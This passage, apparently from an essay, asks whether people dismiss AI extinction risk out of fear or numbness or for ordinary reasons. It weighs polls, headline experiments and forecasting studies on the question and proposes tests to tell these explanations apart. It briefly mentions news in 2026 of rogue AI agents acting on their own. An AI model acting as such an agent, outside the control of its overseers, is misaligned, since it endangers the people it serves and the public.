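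Numbing of this kind would undermine the first premise of the denial claim, that extinction frightens people. Numbness doesn't explain disbelief by itself, since a person can feel nothing about the distant death of the sun and still be certain it will happen. But someone who feels little about AI extinction has little reason to examine the arguments, and may go on assuming it is science fiction.

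In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States, and British students, to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and said that extinction needs to be prevented. But most did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Only about a quarter of the Americans thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

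Someone who carefully counted deaths would give the same answer, so it need not be a sign of numbing. In the second outcome, 6.4 billion of 8 billion people die, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion deaths. Extinction is uniquely bad only if one also counts everyone who would have lived later. More participants judged it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that the future would otherwise be extremely good. Participants seem to have been thinking about the victims rather than avoiding an upsetting thought, since they readily considered the future once somebody mentioned it.

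The study didn't measure how afraid people were or how likely they thought extinction was. Its results suggest that people who hear the word "extinction" think of a very large disaster rather than the end of everything. If so, they may feel about as much emotion at a warning of AI extinction as they do about other very large disasters they have read about. The surveys on nuclear war suggest that this is not much from day to day.

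### Telling numbness from denial

A numb person and a person in denial can both look calm and do nothing. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure feeling and estimated probability separately and see how each responds to a change. The table shows what we would expect if people deny the danger, numb themselves to it as Lifton described, or never felt much about it.

| What the researcher does | Denial | Defensive numbing | Little feeling to begin with |
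|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a probability | Lower than the person's evidence supports | In line with the evidence | In line with whatever evidence the person has noticed |
| Makes the danger vivid, with no new evidence | Estimate falls, or the person turns away | Feeling stays flat or shuts down further | Worry rises and the estimate stays the same |
| Offers an effective way to prevent it | Estimate of the danger without prevention rises | Feeling returns | Little change |
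| Offers free information about the danger | The person avoids it | The person can take it in calmly | The person reads it if it seems interesting |

The surveys on nuclear war fit the last column best. People gave nuclear war a fairly high probability and felt afraid when the subject came up. After watching *The Day After*, they worried more but didn't change their estimates. Some viewers called antinuclear groups and a toll-free number, mainly to ask for information, which people avoiding the subject would not do. But the callers were a small minority, and there is no record of the people who changed the channel.

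The first row is the hardest to apply, because researchers seldom know what probability a person's evidence supports. They can get around this by comparing people who have the same evidence but different amounts to lose, as Lehman and Taylor did with the two kinds of dormitory. That comparison is impossible for human extinction, because everyone would die. Researchers could instead vary when extinction might happen. People told that it is possible within 20 years have more to fear for themselves than people told that it is possible in a 20-year period starting in 2150. If the evidence for both periods is equally strong and people still think extinction is much less likely in the nearer one, they may be denying the danger. People who are merely numb should think it about equally likely in both.

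## Surveys and experiments on AI extinction

In late September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

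These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that people in general deny the risk because it frightens them. People who do this would likely say they aren't concerned, but only a quarter of Americans said that. Some of that quarter must doubt the risk for other reasons, so the share who deny it out of fear is probably smaller.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could honestly tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned." Some respondents may also have been thinking of disasters that humans cause with AI's help. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

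### How likely people think it is

More people say they are concerned about extinction than say it is likely. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a September survey for Politico, the research firm Public First asked Americans how great the risk was, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. An older YouGov survey (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

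| Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17 percent almost certain, 20 percent significant, 26 percent moderate |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27 percent likely |
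| 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which causes of human extinction are most likely? | 16 percent picked robots or AI |

(The questions are in shortened form.)

If the 73 percent and the 27 percent had come from the same people on the same day, at least 46 percent of them (73 − 27) would have been concerned about human survival without thinking extinction likely. Concern is therefore a poor measure of belief. Still, 27 percent amounts to tens of millions of Americans who say they expect AI to wipe out humanity.

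It isn't clear how seriously to take these answers. In Politico's poll, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain. That is more pessimistic than Hubinger's warning of a chance above 10 percent, which caused a stir, though his estimate covered only the next decade and the poll apparently set no time limit. Some people may choose the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reads the poll partly this way, as a reminder of how deep negative opinion of AI goes. The middle of Politico's scale is also vague, since a "moderate risk" of extinction could mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another.

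People may also use the word "likely" loosely. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults about several possible futures for AI. Android Central (2025) reports that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, and that 61 percent think it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. If more than 50 percent gave the first answer and 61 percent the second, at least 11 percent must have given both. The two answers are compatible, because a machine less intelligent than we are could still help to start a nuclear war, but Hubinger and Bengio warn about a different scenario.

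In Jain's figures, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent both thought so and left AI off their list of the two most important issues. So about 2 percent of all voters thought extinction likely and listed AI, which is one in fourteen of those who thought it likely. Six percent of all voters listed AI, so the figure among everyone else was about one in eighteen (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these fractions rough, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as an important issue.

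Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people notice AI's effects in their own lives. That fits the hypothesis that people feel too little about extinction, and Americans in the 1980s who expected a nuclear war were similarly calm. People who tell a pollster that extinction is likely, then rank AI below the cost of living as a concern, are not denying the risk in their answers.

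From YouGov's list of causes of extinction, 55 percent of respondents chose nuclear war and only 16 percent chose AI, which also came behind climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Extinction would be equally final whatever the cause, so if the horror of the outcome made people reject it, they should have rejected every cause about equally. Something other than how bad extinction would be must therefore make AI extinction less believable than nuclear extinction. Perhaps the difference is that people have seen what nuclear weapons do, or that they have heard about them for longer.

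A defender of the denial claim could reply that each cause of extinction frightens people differently, and that a machine that turns on its makers is more disturbing than a bomb. That may be true, though decades of research have found nuclear hazards to be among the most dreaded. The survey's limit of three choices is a larger problem, because someone could think AI quite likely to cause extinction and still rank it fourth. The survey also took place a year before the warnings of September 2026.

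### Before and after the warnings of 2026

Jain's 27 percent in June and the 37 percent in September who chose "significant" or "almost certain" do not show that belief rose by 10 points, because the June poll asked voters whether extinction was likely and the September poll asked adults to grade a risk. To measure how the warnings changed belief, pollsters would ideally have asked the same people about the probability of extinction in June and again in October.

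Pollsters got mixed results from the questions they did repeat. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. YouGov, however, titled its report on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both can be right, since news about rogue agents could raise people's concerns without giving them much reason to change their minds about whether AI is useful at work.

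YouGov has the longest polling record on extinction itself, having repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November of that year the figure was 43 percent of 1,989, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 percent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov found concern rising again after March 2025.

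The later rise in concern occurred among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in the latest survey. Both groups saw AI improve over the same three years. Fear would explain the gap only if conservatives became more likely than liberals to deny frightening things after 2023. A simpler explanation is that people follow politicians they trust. According to Blaze Media, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence in September, and President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that America should lead the AI race.

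The parties differed less when Public First asked about the size of the risk. On each side, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 17 percent of the right and 26 percent of the left saw a significant risk. People who say they are concerned may be expressing support for regulation as well as worry, which would make answers about concern more partisan than estimates of probability.

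A rise in belief after September would, like the Dutch surveys after Chernobyl, count against the idea that frightening news makes most people disbelieve. It would not show that fear caused the rise, because a warning from a safety researcher at a leading AI company is also evidence of the risk.

A fall in people's estimates would be more interesting, because frightening news with no reassuring facts in it gives an unbiased person little reason to become less worried. But people who took the warnings for marketing might also lower their estimates, out of annoyance. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people could react this way. If the selective version of the denial claim is right, there would instead be more people at both ends of the scale, and the average might not change.

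The warnings did affect how some people say they use AI. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that, after the warnings appeared, almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less. Most had cut down rather than stopped. This is an odd response to a danger of extinction, since one person's use of a chatbot has almost no effect on it, but people who had dismissed the subject would be unlikely to respond this way.

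### How many people are afraid

Most pollsters ask about concern, which people can report without feeling much, but some have asked about fear directly. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI. The most popular was "cautious", at 54 percent, followed by "concerned" at 47 percent, "skeptical" at 38 percent and "scared" at 23 percent. In Britain, researchers at King's College London found that 41 percent of the public were afraid of AI, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

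About half as many Americans called themselves scared as concerned. Even when 73 percent of people in a poll express concern about human survival, most of the public may not be frightened. If so, premise 1 of the denial claim, that the scenario frightens people, is false for a large part of the public.

The frightened people may also have been worried about their jobs without thinking about extinction. In the British findings, which were mostly about work, 57 percent expected widespread unemployment and seven in ten worried about the economic effects.

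These totals don't show whether the 23 percent who are scared think AI extinction more or less probable than everybody else does. To find out, a pollster would have to ask each person how frightening and how probable the scenario is, then compare the answers. This would be easy and would at least identify people who fear AI extinction but think it almost impossible. As with the Norwich and Swiss surveys, it would miss anyone whose denial had already removed the fear.

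### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The experiments tested messages about AI much as research on fear appeals tests messages about smoking. Some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits.

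The experiments tested the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but did not reduce their concern about current harms. Participants were much more concerned about current harms than catastrophic risks to begin with.

The rise in concern is evidence against the general version of the denial claim. Participants had just read an alarming headline about AI that offered no way to prevent the danger. According to Witte's model, that combination should produce denial, but on average they became more concerned. This is the most direct experimental evidence available on how the public responds to warnings of AI catastrophe.

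The result is weaker evidence against the selective version, because average concern could rise even if a minority became less convinced. It also doesn't show whether participants thought a catastrophe was more probable, only that they were more concerned. Nor does it isolate the effect of fear, since a headline saying AI could end humanity can frighten readers but also shows them that a newspaper takes the idea seriously. And most people can read a headline without feeling afraid, in which case they had no fear to defend themselves against.

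*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence that warnings don't distract individual readers, but notes that they could still affect which problems governments and funders attend to.

A follow-up experiment could present the same facts in more and less frightening ways, describing the end of humanity to some participants in a sentence and to others through the last day of a named family. If the family's story lowered participants' estimates of the probability of extinction, that would be the first direct sign that fear makes people disbelieve in AI extinction. The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the detailed story lowered estimates because it reminded readers of a film.

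### AI on the rating scales

Researchers have studied attitudes to AI extensively, but they have mostly asked about its everyday uses rather than the risk of extinction. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and sorted them by the kind of AI concerned, such as AI in healthcare, policing or schools, driverless cars and chatbots. They were surprised to find that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at most mental tasks, was "almost absent" from the empirical work.

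General ratings of AI risk are limited as evidence of what people think about extinction. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 percent thought the same of its risk to the average American. If people had been thinking of extinction, the two figures should have been nearly equal, because extinction would kill the average American too. They were probably thinking of harms that society can suffer while most of its members carry on, such as job losses or fake news.

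Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating feeling from belief. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, in areas such as driving, medicine, art, politics and war. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. Risk and benefit ratings together accounted for about 96 percent of the differences in overall ratings between developments. Likelihood ratings had no significant relation to overall ratings.

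On average, people rated the developments they disliked most as neither the least likely nor the most likely. They should have rated them least likely if unpleasantness made people disbelieve, and most likely if it made people believe. These are averages across developments, so they could hide opposite tendencies in different people, as in the case of Anna, Ben and Cara. Most of the developments were also a long way from extinction, and some, such as a computer that paints, would frighten few people.

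The study also bears on the affect heuristic, which implies that people who like a technology see less risk in it. To explain disbelief in extinction, the heuristic would have to affect how likely people think extinction is. But in Germany, how much people liked a development was almost unrelated to whether they expected it.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applies latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, to a national Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 respondents. Answers to nine questions about AI produced four groups: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8 percent), Extreme Alarm (29.1 percent), Moderate Skeptics (17.5 percent) and AI Ambivalent (10.6 percent).

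The groups that were more concerned about AI also saw more danger on the roads, such as from speeding and drunk drivers. Rafe and colleagues think this reflects people's general outlook on the world. It could also come from a lifelong tendency to worry, or from a habit of choosing high numbers when answering surveys. Any of these would mean that someone's opinion of AI depends partly on her own disposition, which should concern believers and sceptics equally.

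In data like these, a person who denied the dangers of AI because they frightened her would appear calm about AI but as worried as anyone about speeding. That isn't the typical pattern, but the Pew questions were about AI in society and daily life, where there is less to deny. Rafe and colleagues describe AI as novel and hard to control, in the terms of Slovic's map, but they took this description from earlier work and did not test it by asking people to rate AI for dread.

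### The reasons people give

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers had signed the statement. In a first survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey, in which 31.2 percent disagreed and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted these comments by theme, and one comment could contain several themes.

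| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 percent |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4 percent |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6 percent |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8 percent |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 percent |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0 percent |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9 percent |

The most common objection was that other problems, such as climate change or war, were more urgent. Several people who made it complained that comparing AI to nuclear war was excessive. Of the 31.2 percent who disagreed with the statement, 23.4 percent said outright that AI would not cause extinction, which is about 7 percent of everyone surveyed. More people surely doubted it, because respondents could disagree without mentioning extinction, and some who agreed may have thought the risk tiny. Still, the flat, dismissive disbelief that PauseAI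 describes was rare in these answers.

Many of the reasons were ordinary inferences from experience. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointed out that we were still here 39 years later. Others believed that a programmed machine can only do what its programmers tell it. That is mistaken about modern AI, but it has no obvious connection to fear. Younger people cited other priorities more often than older people (43.3 against 27.8 percent), and many named climate change, which would offer little comfort to someone trying to avoid thoughts of catastrophe.

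A few comments do look like what Turing called "heads in the sand". One person wrote, "I don't like the fearful/pessimistic approach", and said we should embrace AI. Another objected to all the "doom and gloom". But even these people may have decided for other reasons that AI was safe, and simply disliked the tone of the debate.

The reasons people give can't rule out a motive they haven't noticed. If fear makes people disbelieve, it presumably does so by making reassuring arguments seem better than they are, and people then report those arguments in good faith. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who wrongly saw the safe pattern would have said they chose "left" because it looked left. People in denial and people with honest doubts would give the same reasons, so we can't use those reasons to distinguish them. Believers also cite arguments rather than moods, so their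 reasons can't rule out an unnoticed motive either.

A more revealing test is whether people's doubt weakens when their reason for it stops applying. Someone who doubted the danger only because Siri was hopeless should doubt it less as AI improves. If he finds a new objection each time events remove the old one, his disbelief rests on something other than the reason he gives. That might be fear, or it might be a sound general rule, learned since 1984, that predictions of doom don't come true. One could distinguish the two by asking him about a frightening prediction and a dull one that have failed equally often, since a general rule should make him sceptical of both.

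### Why specialists doubt it

Members of the public can dismiss AI extinction because they know little about AI, but that doesn't explain the scepticism of computer scientists and philosophers. That scepticism has at least four explanations besides fear.

The simplest explanation is that people find the arguments for AI extinction unconvincing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that we should lower our estimates of the risk because the developments that should come before a catastrophe, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, have not appeared after 60 years of research. How much we should lower them depends on how soon we should have expected those developments. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a 10 percent chance and thinks that, if it is coming, there was a 20 percent chance of seeing such developments by 2025. Their absence multiplies the odds by 0.8, from 1:9 to about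 1:11, so the estimate falls only to about 8 percent. A steep drop would be justified only if the developments should almost certainly have appeared already.

People who doubt the risk because they see no signs of it should become more worried when signs appear, whereas people who doubt it out of fear would have more to deny. By September 2026 rogue AI agents were in the news, so people who had relied on the absence of signs in 2025 had at least some reason to reconsider. Bengio changed his mind in this way after ChatGPT was released.

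Other specialists object to how much attention extinction gets and say little about whether it is likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It replies that we can care about both, and that most of the dismissive commentators it discusses just want short-term risks to come first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, presents the distraction argument as a chain of claims, for instance that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this draws attention away from present harms. It questions each link. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and investment need not make anyone forget present harms.

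Even if the distraction argument were sound, it would not change the probability of extinction. Critics who are motivated by it should soften if they learn that the warnings don't distract anybody, as Hoes and Gilardi found for ordinary readers. They should also object just as much to a boring distraction. People driven by fear would have no reason to do either.

*Facing AI extinction*, by the AI researcher David Krueger, traces his colleagues' dismissiveness to the culture of the field, where repeated hype had made it embarrassing to talk about what would happen if AI succeeded. If he is right, researchers who lived through the disappointments should be more dismissive than equally informed newcomers, and both groups should pay more attention to a warning from a respected colleague than to the same warning from an outsider. Fear would not explain either difference, since extinction is equally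 frightening whoever warns of it. Bengio and other eminent researchers were taken seriously where philosophers had not been, which fits Krueger's account, though the researchers may also have had better arguments.

A researcher whose salary, shares and reputation depend on AI also has a motive to doubt that it is dangerous, whether or not the danger scares her. If self-interest explains her doubt, she should play down any risk that might bring regulation, including ones that frighten few people, such as copyright claims, and she should become more candid after leaving the industry. Coxon, for example, spoke out when resigning from Anthropic. But Hubinger gave his warning while still employed there, and many people suspect the companies of issuing warnings to attract investors, so financial interest could push either way.

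YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, without naming AI. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were concerned, compared with 41 percent of the public. If a professional stake in technology made people deny its dangers, we would expect the first figure to be clearly lower. But most technology workers have never built an advanced AI system, so this is weak evidence about those who have.

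For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The typical concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. After long discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

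They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point. The disagreement therefore wasn't mainly about what AI will do in the next few years.

The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity, a category that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. People who couldn't bear the idea of AI ruining humanity would be unlikely to put the chance as high as 30 percent. The sceptics seem to think that dangerous AI is a long way off, or that it would take a long time to defeat us.

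The sceptics' answers could also reflect fear. If their 0.12 percent risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would come to only about 1.5 percent over a thousand years, so they must expect nearly all the danger to fall after their own deaths. Someone protecting herself from a frightening thought would want to believe that. But the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, and anyone who expects slow progress in AI would give similar answers without being afraid. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask sceptics when they expect AI to reach impressive but harmless abilities, such as proving theorems. Sceptics who expect slow progress should give late dates for those abilities too, while fear would give them no reason to.
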